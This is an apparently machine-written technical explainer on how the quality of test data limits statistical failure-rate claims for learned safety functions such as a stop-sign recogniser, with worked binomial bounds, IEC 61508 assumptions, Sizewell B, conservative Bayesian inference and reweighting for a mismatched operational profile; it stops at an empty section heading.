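# How Test Data Quality Limits Failure-Rate Claims for Learned Safety Functions

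## What does a failure-rate claim assume about the test data?

A learned safety function is a safety-related task that a machine performs wholly or partly with a model derived from data, such as recognising stop signs in camera images or detecting obstacles on a railway track. Some of the model's mistakes can hurt people, so developers need to show that the dangerous ones are rare enough. They usually run a statistical test, in which they try the model on a large set of examples with known correct answers, count the failures, and calculate how high the failure rate in use could plausibly be. The result is a failure-rate claim, such as that the function misses fewer than 2 stop signs in 1,000, at a confidence of 99.99%. The confidence level describes the test procedure, which will wrongly pass a function at most once in 10,000 tries if the function's true failure rate exceeds the limit.

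The arithmetic behind such a claim is standard. Whether the number describes anything on a real road depends on the test data.

### A recogniser that must not miss stop signs

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified example in which a vehicle must stop at every intersection with a stop sign. A learned component takes a camera image and reports whether it contains a stop sign. A safety-related failure, meaning a wrong output that can contribute to harm, occurs when the image contains a stop sign but the component reports none, without warning that the answer is doubtful. Reporting a sign where there is none is also a mistake, but it does not count here because it cannot cause the vehicle to miss a required stop. The test therefore needs only images that contain stop signs.

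The target is a failure probability below 0.002, at a confidence of 0.9999. To meet it with 100,000 test images, the developer must find fewer than 149 misses. This limit is lower than 200, which is 0.002 of the images, because a lucky sample could make a recogniser look better than it is. A missed sign does not always cause an accident, and the vehicle may lower the risk further by combining the camera with other sources of information.

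The example treats one image of one sign as one occasion on which the function must work. Real vehicles film a sign for several seconds, so someone has to decide what counts as one occasion. In aviation, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires the chance of not detecting a particular airport sign to stay below 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. The component confirms a sign only after enough hits in a run of images, so the miss rate per image differs from the failure rate per operation. Suppose a recogniser needs three hits in ten images and misses one image in ten. It fails to confirm about four signs in ten million if the misses are independent, but one sign in ten if all ten images succeed or fail together.

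### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

Once the developer freezes the trained model, a recogniser of this kind is a deterministic program, so it is either always right or always wrong on a given image. Engineers call such failures systematic, in contrast to the random failure of a worn relay. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, classes all software failures as systematic. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics still has a place in judging software, although people sometimes infer the opposite from this classification. The program always fails on a given bad input, but the process that delivers inputs may well be random. For example, nobody knows which signs a car will meet next week, or in what light and behind which branches.

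Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes not knowing which inputs trigger failures from not knowing which inputs will arrive. Testing can reduce the first kind of ignorance, but even an assessor with a complete list of triggers would not know which inputs the system will encounter on the road.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) labels every possible input 1 if the program handles it correctly and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that an input drawn at random, with the frequencies that inputs have in use, is a 0.

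Nobody can list every possible image, so assessors group inputs into kinds. The definition then becomes a weighted sum:

pfd = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

Here pᵢ is the share of occasions in use that belong to kind i, and qᵢ is the probability of failure on an input of that kind. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use this form for nuclear protection systems, where the kinds are types of plant incident.

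So the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to its pfd. Zhao recounts a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of those faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

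Kläs and colleagues think a probabilistic target is especially sensible for learned components, because faults almost certainly remain after development and there are good techniques for estimating how often they will be triggered in use.

### Failures per occasion and failures per hour

The pfd suits on-demand functions, such as an emergency shutdown, which act when an event calls for them. A continuous function, such as collision avoidance, works all the time, and its natural measure is a failure rate per hour or per mile. Some devices have one function of each type. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a household fuse, which continuously lets current through and breaks the circuit on demand. Similarly, a stop-sign recogniser processes every frame, but the safety function matters only when there is a sign.

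IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates.

| Level | Low-demand functions: dangerous failures per demand | High-demand and continuous functions: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

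The stop-sign recogniser is not a SIL 2 function, even though its target of 0.002 falls in the SIL 2 band for demands. The bands apply to a whole safety function, and the recogniser is only part of one. Functions with frequent demands also belong in the hourly column. A car that meets two stop signs an hour and misses 0.002 of them misses 0.004 an hour, which is 400 times the upper limit of SIL 1 if every miss counts as dangerous. The target therefore makes sense only if other parts of the vehicle catch most of the misses.

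The standard's per-demand measure also fits software poorly, because it is an average unavailability, roughly the share of time in which the system cannot respond at all. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* points out that a program can be available all the time and still give wrong answers, so its unavailability may be zero while its pfd is not. The bands are useful for little more than orders of magnitude.

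### Representativeness and coverage

A failure-rate claim needs a defined set of conditions in which it applies. For automated vehicles, this set is the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the places, weather, times of day and types of road in which the designers intend the function to work. Kläs and colleagues call it the target application scope and give the example "public streets in Germany".

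The ODD defines what can occur but not how often. The operational profile gives the probability of each kind of input in use, which is the weight pᵢ in the sum above. The test profile gives the share of each kind of input in the test data.

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose drivers meet 80% of stop signs by day and 20% by night, and the recogniser misses 0.001 of the signs by day and 0.005 by night. Its pfd is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.0018, just inside the target. Four test sets, each with perfect labels and enormous size, would give these results:

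| Test set | Day | Night | Miss rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in use | 80% | 20% | 0.0018 |
| Mostly day | 95% | 5% | 0.0012 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 0.0030 |
| Day only | 100% | 0% | 0.0010 |

Only the test set with the same mix of day and night as in use is representative, meaning that its test profile matches the operational profile. Coverage is a separate property, which measures how much of the range of relevant conditions appears in the test data, regardless of frequency. The mostly-day set and the set with equal shares both cover day and night, but both give the wrong failure rate. The day-only set also lacks coverage, and its results show no sign of the problem at night.

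The pfd also depends on the pattern of use as much as on the software. In a delivery fleet that meets 40% of its signs at night, the same recogniser's pfd rises to 0.0026, and the function no longer meets its target even though the software is unchanged.

Wiesbrock (2026) makes the same point in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by reweighting their results if they had known the true proportions.

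A random sample from real use is representative by design, but it does not guarantee coverage. Suppose snow hides part of the sign in one encounter in 1,000, and the recogniser misses half of those signs. Snow alone then contributes 0.0005 to the pfd, a quarter of the target. Yet a random sample of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of containing no such sign. Engineers can deliberately seek out these cases, and combinatorial testing does roughly that by picking similar numbers of each combination of conditions. But snow is then far more common in the test data than in real use, so the raw failure rate does not reflect the failure rate in real use.

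### What IEC 61508 assumes about statistical tests

Engineers set out claims of this kind in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to its evidence and assumptions in a form others can audit. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual shape as a tree. The main claim is the root, and engineers keep splitting it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the recogniser, the root is the claim that the pfd is below 0.002. One branch contains the test result, and another must contain the argument that the test data justify applying that result to German roads.

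For conventional software, much of what this branch must contain has been on paper for years. Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions in IEC 61508 for statistical testing of functions with infrequent demands:

1. The test data have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. The test runs are statistically independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure.
3. An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs.
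4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. No test ends in failure.

A nuclear protection system, which shuts down a reactor when temperature, pressure or another reading leaves the safe range, nearly meets all of these assumptions. The system normally resets after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next. Failures are easy to recognise because every simulated incident should end in a shutdown. Engineers put the protection system at the Sizewell B power station in England through 5,000 simulated demands to support a pfd of 0.001. If a test fails, they correct the software and start again from zero.

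Even there, the matching distribution is the difficult assumption, because nobody knows exactly how often each type of incident will happen. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions must be identical, "not merely similar", and give an example. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it routinely fails at its normal job. The maintainer's operating records contain no such episodes. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software fails, even though the new use matches the old in every other respect.

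They go further for an operating system with millions of hours of logs, where they would require exactly the recorded inputs to recur. That seems stricter than is mathematically necessary. A random sample can support a claim about inputs it does not contain, as long as future inputs come from the same source with the same frequencies. But there is often no assurance that a log is such a sample.

The standard is inconsistent about how test data should be distributed. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, quotes two clauses from Annex D, the part on statistical evaluation, that require test data distributed as in operation. Two other clauses call for tests spread evenly over the input space or over the program's properties. Even spreading may be a reasonable way to look for faults, but the resulting failure rate applies to a pattern of use that does not occur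 on any road. Voting on a third edition of this part of the standard, with a rewritten Annex D, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 2010 edition remains in force for now.

### Three conditions for learned components

Kläs and colleagues state three conditions for the data used to test a learned component. The data must be unseen, meaning that nobody used them to train or optimise the model. The inputs must be representative of the target application scope. The data must also pair inputs with the correct intended outcomes, so that an image with a stop sign is labelled "stop sign". Jöckel and colleagues trace all three conditions to the statistical idea that the items in a random sample are independent and come from the same distribution.

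| IEC 61508 assumption | Condition for learned components |
|---|---|
| Same distribution as in operation | Representative inputs |
| Every failure detected | Correct relation between input and outcome |
| Independent runs | No separate condition, though it underlies all three |
| More than 100 tests | None; the required confidence sets the number |
| No failures | None; the calculation allows for some |
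| No counterpart | Unseen data |

The test does not use the zero-failure rule because a learned system would have no realistic chance of meeting it. Wiesbrock argues that such a system will always have some shortcomings, and that engineers cannot fix one misclassified image the way they fix a faulty line of code. The test therefore allows a limited number of failures, such as the 148 misses permitted in the stop-sign example.

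Unseen data is a new condition because training fits a model's parameters to a set of examples, and the model then does better on those examples than on others. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) report that a small classifier of points on a square had an error rate of 0.0005 on the training data and 0.0180 on the test data. Against a target of 0.002, a test on the training data would have passed this model, even though its error rate on the test data is nine times the target. Developers at least control this condition, since they can lock the test data away.

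They have much less control over representativeness, which is probably the hardest assumption for learned functions to meet. A reactor's safety analysis supplies a finite list of incident types, but no list of street scenes could be complete. Zhao and colleagues add that developers often deliberately collect similar amounts of data for each category, because they want good performance everywhere and may not yet know the operational profile. Matching the shares of a few broad categories is not enough either. Zhao (2026) notes that a model can give different answers for two images that look the same to a person, so the variation within "night" has to match as well as the share of night.

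The assumption that the test detects every failure is almost as hard to meet. The right answer in a reactor test is always a shutdown, but an image test takes its right answers from annotators, who make mistakes. Kläs and colleagues observe that images that are hard to label correctly are often also hard for the model, so labelling errors are likely to be concentrated among the images the model gets wrong. The stop-sign test also uses only images in which somebody found a stop sign, so it leaves out any faded sign that the annotator overlooked. If the target failure rate is 0.002, one undetected miss per 1,000 images accounts for half the allowed failures.

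Test images for a recogniser are not independent, because neighbouring frames show the same sign and images from one drive share a camera, a town and the weather. Zhao (2026) warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. IEC 61508 addresses a different source of dependence, a program whose memory carries over from one run to the next. A recogniser that treats each image separately has no such memory, so in that respect it does better than many control programs.

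Kläs and colleagues doubt that developers can realistically improve test data until the remaining defects are too small to matter. They judge that in most real settings this would cost far more than anyone could reasonably spend, though they base this on experience from data science projects and discussions with practitioners, not on measurements. The remaining defects then have to be quantified and included in the calculation.

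## How much test data is needed even if its quality is perfect?

Even if the test images are unseen, representative, correctly labelled and independent, they show only a sample of the signs that cars will encounter, so a poor recogniser can do well on them by chance. The amount of data needed depends on how small the risk of this must be.

### A test without failures

If a function's pfd is q, it handles one random demand correctly with probability 1 − q, and N independent demands in a row with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. The assessor picks a small probability α, which is the acceptable risk of passing a bad function, and finds the q at which a clean run would have exactly that probability:

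(1 − q)ᴺ = α

A function with a higher pfd would produce a clean run less often than that. After a clean run, the assessor therefore claims that the pfd is at most q, at a confidence of 1 − α. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost equal to −q, which gives a formula simple enough for mental arithmetic:

q ≈ ln(1/α) / N

The standard example is a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence. Since ln(100) is 4.605, the approximation gives 4,605 demands without a failure. The exact equation gives 4,603. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602, which differs only by rounding.

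| Highest pfd in the claim | Clean tests for 95% confidence | For 99% | For 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1,497 | 2,301 | 4,601 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 9.2 billion |

Making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests, but raising confidence from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number. The stop-sign target needs almost the same number of clean tests as the standard example because its limit and its ln(1/α) are both twice as large.

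### Allowing for some misses

A learned recogniser will probably miss some signs in any large test. The assessor then needs the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N tests, which is a sum over the possible numbers of failures:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) N! / (i! (N − i)!) × qⁱ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = α

The q that solves this equation is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. With k = 0, it reduces to the formula for a test with no misses. A single miss raises the number of images needed for the stop-sign claim from 4,601 to nearly 5,900.

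| Stop-sign images | Most misses that still support the claim | Miss rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 4,601 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 148 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,835 | 0.0018 |

The third row is the example from Kläs and colleagues. A recogniser with a pfd of exactly 0.002 would have 148 misses or fewer in about 7 of every 100,000 such tests, below the permitted 10. The exact bound would also allow 149 misses, so their limit of 148 is one miss stricter than necessary.

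A small test can also fail a recogniser that meets its target. The recogniser in the earlier day-and-night example meets its target with a pfd of 0.0018, but in a test of 100,000 images it would miss about 180 signs and would pass less than 1% of the time. With a million images, it would pass about 80% of the time. A developer whose function is only slightly better than required therefore needs far more data than the minimum to have a good chance of passing.

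### Sizewell B

The Sizewell B reactor, which had a computer-based primary protection system, shows what these numbers meant for a real safety case. According to an October 1991 ministerial statement, recorded in the UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing.

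The original target was a pfd no worse than 0.0001. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. Engineers then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and concluded that 0.001 was enough for the software, because Sizewell B also had a secondary protection system, built from simpler hardware, for which they could make a stronger claim.

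The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the production process and extensive static analysis (examining the code without running it). Statistical testing came only after they had licensed the reactor. If all 5,000 simulated demands succeed, they give 99.3% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001, but only 39% confidence that it is below 0.0001. Supporting the original target at 99% confidence would have required nine times as many tests without a failure.

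So the claim became supportable mainly because another part of the plant provided some of the required safety. The stop-sign target of 0.002 likewise depends on the rest of the vehicle. Statistical testing remains part of British nuclear practice. EDF Energy (2024) lists it among the ways to build confidence in a device independently of its manufacturer, in addition to assessing how well the manufacturer produced it.

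### Why very low targets are out of reach

Other industries set much stricter targets. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The overall chance is higher because each aircraft has many critical systems.

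Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software against a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

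Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with the test results. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer has no prior opinion about it. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. It would need a billion failure-free hours behind it to have the same chance of running for a billion more.

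Finding and fixing faults during the test does not avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of bug removal, and extrapolated the trend. They projected that the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it brings less improvement. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failure. Retraining a learned component raises the same problem, since it can change the model's outputs on any input.

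A developer's past successes give only limited assurance about its next system. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failure.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives the best-known figures for automated vehicles. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula for a clean run, automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would have to drive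 the same total distance.

That is the easiest case, in which nobody dies during the test. If the vehicles' true fatality rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that they are safer. If the rate were 5% lower, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles. More frequent events require fewer miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

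Butler and Finelli identify an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a test for the aviation target would last about 1.3 years. A stop-sign recogniser seems to fit this exception. At that speed, it could process 100,000 stored images in under three hours, whereas a car that meets two signs an hour would need 50,000 hours to encounter that many. But somebody has to collect the images first, and Butler and Finelli point out that engineers must also determine whether each answer is correct.

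Testing can therefore easily verify component targets such as 0.002. But suppose the recogniser alone had to keep missed signs below 10⁻⁷ an hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. At two signs an hour, its pfd would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. To show this with 99.99% confidence, the developer would need 184 million images without a miss, equivalent to 92 million hours of driving.

### What a confidence level means

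The 99.99% figure describes only the test procedure, so it does not mean that a recogniser that has passed the stop-sign test is 99.99% likely to meet the target.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 programs to a test of 4,603 demands, and every program has a pfd just above 0.001. About ten will pass without a failure, and all ten passes will be wrong, even though the test has its intended 1% error rate. The chance that a pass is right depends partly on how many of the submitted programs are good, which cannot be determined from one program's test results.

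Kalra and Paddock also point out that the procedure has a known chance, before the test, of producing a range that contains the true failure rate, but once the data are in, the calculated range either contains that rate or does not.

A Bayesian assessor can state the probability that the pfd is below the limit, but must first assign a probability to every possible pfd. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) stresses that this is a radically different kind of confidence from the classical one, although people make decisions with either. The two methods can give almost identical numbers. If the assessor initially considers every pfd between 0 and 1 equally likely, the Bayesian calculation for a clean run differs from the classical one by a single test. That initial assumption is odd for safety software, though, since it gives a 50% chance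 that the software fails on more than half of all demands.

Neither calculation accounts for defects in the data. Bishop and colleagues distinguish doubt due to too few tests, which is easy to compute, from doubt about whether the assumptions hold. Doubt about the assumptions should lower an assessor's confidence further, but it is generally harder to quantify and is likely to need expert judgement.

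### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) grew out of an argument that Bishop and colleagues noticed in the Sizewell B discussions. The argument was roughly that if we are reasonably confident the pfd is below 0.0001, we can safely claim 0.001 and treat that as the true value. Bishop and colleagues asked when such reasoning would be sound.

Without test results, an assessor's confidence in a stricter figure is hardly ever enough to support the claim. That confidence would have to reach 99.91%, because the remaining doubt might fall on a system that fails every time. Even a few tests without a failure rule out that extreme case. An assessor who starts with 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.0005 must at first allow for a 1% chance of failure on the next demand. After 50 demands without a failure, that worst-case chance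 falls to 0.00057.

Later work turned this into a general method. The assessor states only the beliefs the evidence can justify, considers every starting distribution that fits them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these distributions gives. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews the simplest theorem, which needs just one substantial belief. That belief is the assessor's confidence θ, before testing, that the pfd is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit b in the claim.

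In the worst case, a good system only just meets its goal, so its pfd is ε. A bad system exceeds the limit by the smallest possible amount, because it is then most likely to survive the test. After n clean tests, the confidence that the pfd is below b is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND example. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver, and wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. The odds must rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles without a fatality instead of 275 million. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident that the vehicle is 100 times safer, it takes 476 million miles.

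The saving depends on how far the odds have to rise. Suppose the assessor of the stop-sign recogniser starts with 90% confidence that its pfd is at most 0.0005. Reaching 99.99% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.002 takes 4,670 clean images, slightly more than the 4,601 the classical test needs.

Failures greatly increase the test mileage needed under CBI. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a fleet has 43 fatalities, and supporting the claim takes 5 billion miles under the classical calculation but 79 billion under CBI. The assessor has not ruled out that a vehicle that meets its goal is far safer than the goal requires, in which case 43 fatalities would be almost impossible. The deaths are therefore strong evidence that the vehicle misses its goal. This matters for learned functions, which usually fail occasionally in tests.

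The assessor must also justify the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for a vehicle, this belief could rest on a simple backup system that does not use machine learning and that engineers can verify conventionally. A recogniser on its own has no such support. If confidence in the recogniser comes from earlier tests on similar images, any defect those images share with the final test set will affect the result twice, through the starting belief and through the final test. No number of clean tests can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal unless the assessor can justify some further belief.

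### More data does not remove bias

All these calculations deal with sampling error, which depends on which signs happen to be in the test. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of images, but a larger test does not by itself reduce bias, such as that caused by too few night scenes.

The earlier day-and-night example shows the difference. Suppose the developer uses the test set that is 95% daytime to support a claim about the delivery fleet, which meets 40% of its signs at night. If each test produces exactly the expected number of misses, the calculated limits at 99.99% confidence are as follows:

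| Images, 95% by day | Misses | Calculated upper limit on the pfd | Actual pfd in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 0.0031 | 0.0026 |
| 100,000 | 120 | 0.0017 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.0013 | 0.0026 |
| 10,000,000 | 12,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0026 |

The smallest test fails to show that the recogniser meets its target of 0.002, which is the right result for this fleet. The recogniser passes the other three tests when it should not, and its apparent margin grows with the size of the test.

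A long run of tests without failures is not enough to show that software is reliable, either. Salako and Zhao point out that the tests may have been too easy, or that failures may have gone unnoticed. In their model, an assessor who even slightly suspects that the test results are linked, and who rules out the possibility that the software is fault-free, eventually loses confidence as failure-free results accumulate.

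## What happens to the claim when test data do not match operation?

A test set with too few night scenes can still support a claim about the delivery fleet if the developer knows how often the fleet drives at night, though the claim is usually weaker. Bishop and Povyakalo calculated how much weaker it is when the tests end without a failure.

### A limit for the wrong mix

As in the weighted sum for the pfd, they divide demands into separate classes, such as signs met by day and by night, with shares pᵢ in use and unknown pfds qᵢ. If the test contains nᵢ demands of class i, the probability that the whole test succeeds is:

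(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − qₘ)^nₘ

The assessor cannot rule out any combination of class pfds for which this probability is at least α. These combinations form the confidence region. The claim has to cover the worst of them, the one with the highest weighted sum.

Since 1 − q is never greater than e^−q, every combination in the region also satisfies a simpler condition:

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ ln(1/α)

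The right-hand side works like a budget. Raising qᵢ by a small amount uses up nᵢ times that amount, and adds pᵢ times that amount to the system's pfd. The worst combination therefore spends the whole budget on the class with the fewest tests relative to its share in use, which gives the bound:

pfd ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

If that class has fewer than ln(1/α) tests (about five at 99% confidence), the formula is still safe but needlessly pessimistic, because it uses a class pfd above 1.

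When the test has the same mix of classes as operation, pᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/N for every class, and the bound is the usual ln(1/α)/N. Otherwise the bound is multiplied by a scale factor S, the largest ratio of a class's share in operation to its share in the test. Bishop and Povyakalo also describe this as a loss of relevant tests, because only N/S of the N tests can be arranged in the operational mix before one class runs out.

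Suppose the recogniser handles about 4,600 images without a miss, 5% of them taken at night. This supports the stop-sign claim of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence for traffic with the same mix. But the delivery fleet encounters 40% of its signs at night, so S is 0.40/0.05 = 8 and the limit rises to 0.016. The developer could restore the claim with eight times as many images of the same mix or with about 1,600 more night images, but adding only day images would not help.

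### Six tests in a rare class

Bishop and Povyakalo's own example has 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five classes.

| Class | Tests | Share in the test | Share in use after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% |

If operation matches the test data, the upper limit on the pfd is 0.001 at 95% confidence. If 0.1 of the operational probability moves from class 5 to class 3, the scale factor is 51 and the formula gives a limit of 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, because six failure-free tests can't exclude a pfd of 0.39 within class 3, which now makes up about a tenth of all demands.

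Adding 300 clean tests to class 3 brings the limit back to 0.001 if the extra demand falls there. But an assessor who knows only that some class may be 0.1 more frequent than expected must consider the other classes too. The worst case is class 1, which has 234 tests for up to 17.8% of use, and the limit is then 0.0023. (Bishop and Povyakalo's table gives 0.0022, but their formula gives 0.0023, which matches their statement that the limit rises by a factor of 2.3.) Adding 300 clean tests to every class, 1,500 in total, restores the limit to 0.001 wherever the extra demand falls.

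Small errors about rare classes therefore matter most. If engineers estimate that a class makes up one demand in a million when it could be one in 10,000, the limit may be 100 times too low. Protecting against this often takes few extra tests. A pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence needs 4,600 tests, and giving each of 50 very rare classes at least five tests adds at most 250. The limit then holds as long as none of these classes exceeds about 0.1% of use. Engineers who know nothing about the profile need far more tests, because any class might make up nearly all of the demand. Each class would need as many tests as the whole claim normally does, so a stop-sign developer with ten classes would need about 46,000 images without a miss.

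An earlier formula by Ehrenberger sums pᵢ²/nᵢ over the classes and multiplies the result by ln(1/α), which amounts to averaging over the classes instead of assuming the worst case. In the five-class example, it gives about 0.006, far below the exact limit of 0.040. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.002, apparently because they left out the logarithm.) The formula is safe only when the test and operational shares are proportional for all classes that occur in use.

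The classes can be segments of a program's code instead of kinds of input. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, used the rates at which the program executes each segment. A typical neural network performs much the same calculation on every image, so this approach works less well and the classes have to come from the scenes.

### Weighting the misses

Bishop and Povyakalo's bound assumes a test without failures, which a learned function rarely achieves. The usual alternative is a stratified estimate, which takes the failure rate in each class and weights it by the class's share in use. Jaworski and Zieliński (2019), in *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions*, use it for a factory with two suppliers, whose parts have different defect rates. With kᵢ failures in nᵢ tests, the estimate for two classes is:

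p₁k₁/n₁ + p₂k₂/n₂

In the mostly-day test of 100,000 images, the recogniser misses 95 of 95,000 signs by day and 25 of 5,000 by night. The raw miss rate is 0.0012. For the delivery fleet, the stratified estimate is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.0026, which is the fleet's actual pfd in this example.

Importance weighting reaches the same figure by giving each image a weight, equal to how likely such an image is in use divided by how likely it was in the test. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the method from the fact that multiplying and dividing by the test probability leaves the average error in use unchanged. A day image has a weight of 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 and a night image a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8. The 95 day misses then count as 60 and the 25 night misses as 200, which makes 260 in 100,000. Where a few classes would be too coarse, weights can vary continuously, for example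 with brightness or distance.

The estimate is now right on average, but it depends heavily on 25 misses. A cautious way to find an upper limit is to give each class half of the permitted error rate, calculate an exact binomial limit for each, and add the two limits, each multiplied by its weight. At 99.99% confidence overall, the limit is 0.0015 for day and 0.0101 for night.

| Test of 100,000 images | Estimated pfd for the fleet | Upper limit |
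|---|---|---|
| Mostly day, raw count | 0.0012 | 0.0017 |
| Mostly day, weighted | 0.0026 | 0.0049 |
| Same mix as the fleet | 0.0026 | 0.0033 |

Weighting corrects the wrong pass given by the raw count, but it can also cause a good recogniser to fail. A recogniser that misses 0.0004 of signs by day and 0.0014 by night has a pfd of 0.0008 in this fleet, well below the target of 0.002. If the mostly-day test produced the expected 38 day misses and 7 night misses, the upper limit would still be 0.0023, which is above the target.

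Adding up separate limits is also overly conservative when there are many classes, because it assumes that every class is at its worst at once. For ten equally common classes, tested equally with no misses, the sum is 12.5 times Bishop and Povyakalo's bound. Jaworski and Zieliński avoid the sum by calculating an interval for the weighted total directly, averaging over all the ways in which defects could be divided between the two suppliers. The stated confidence then holds on average over these divisions but may not hold for the least favourable one, which would concern a safety assessor most. Their shortest interval also fell below its stated confidence for some defect rates until they added a random draw to the calculation, and a safety claim that depends partly on a random number would be hard to justify to a regulator.

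### The effective sample size

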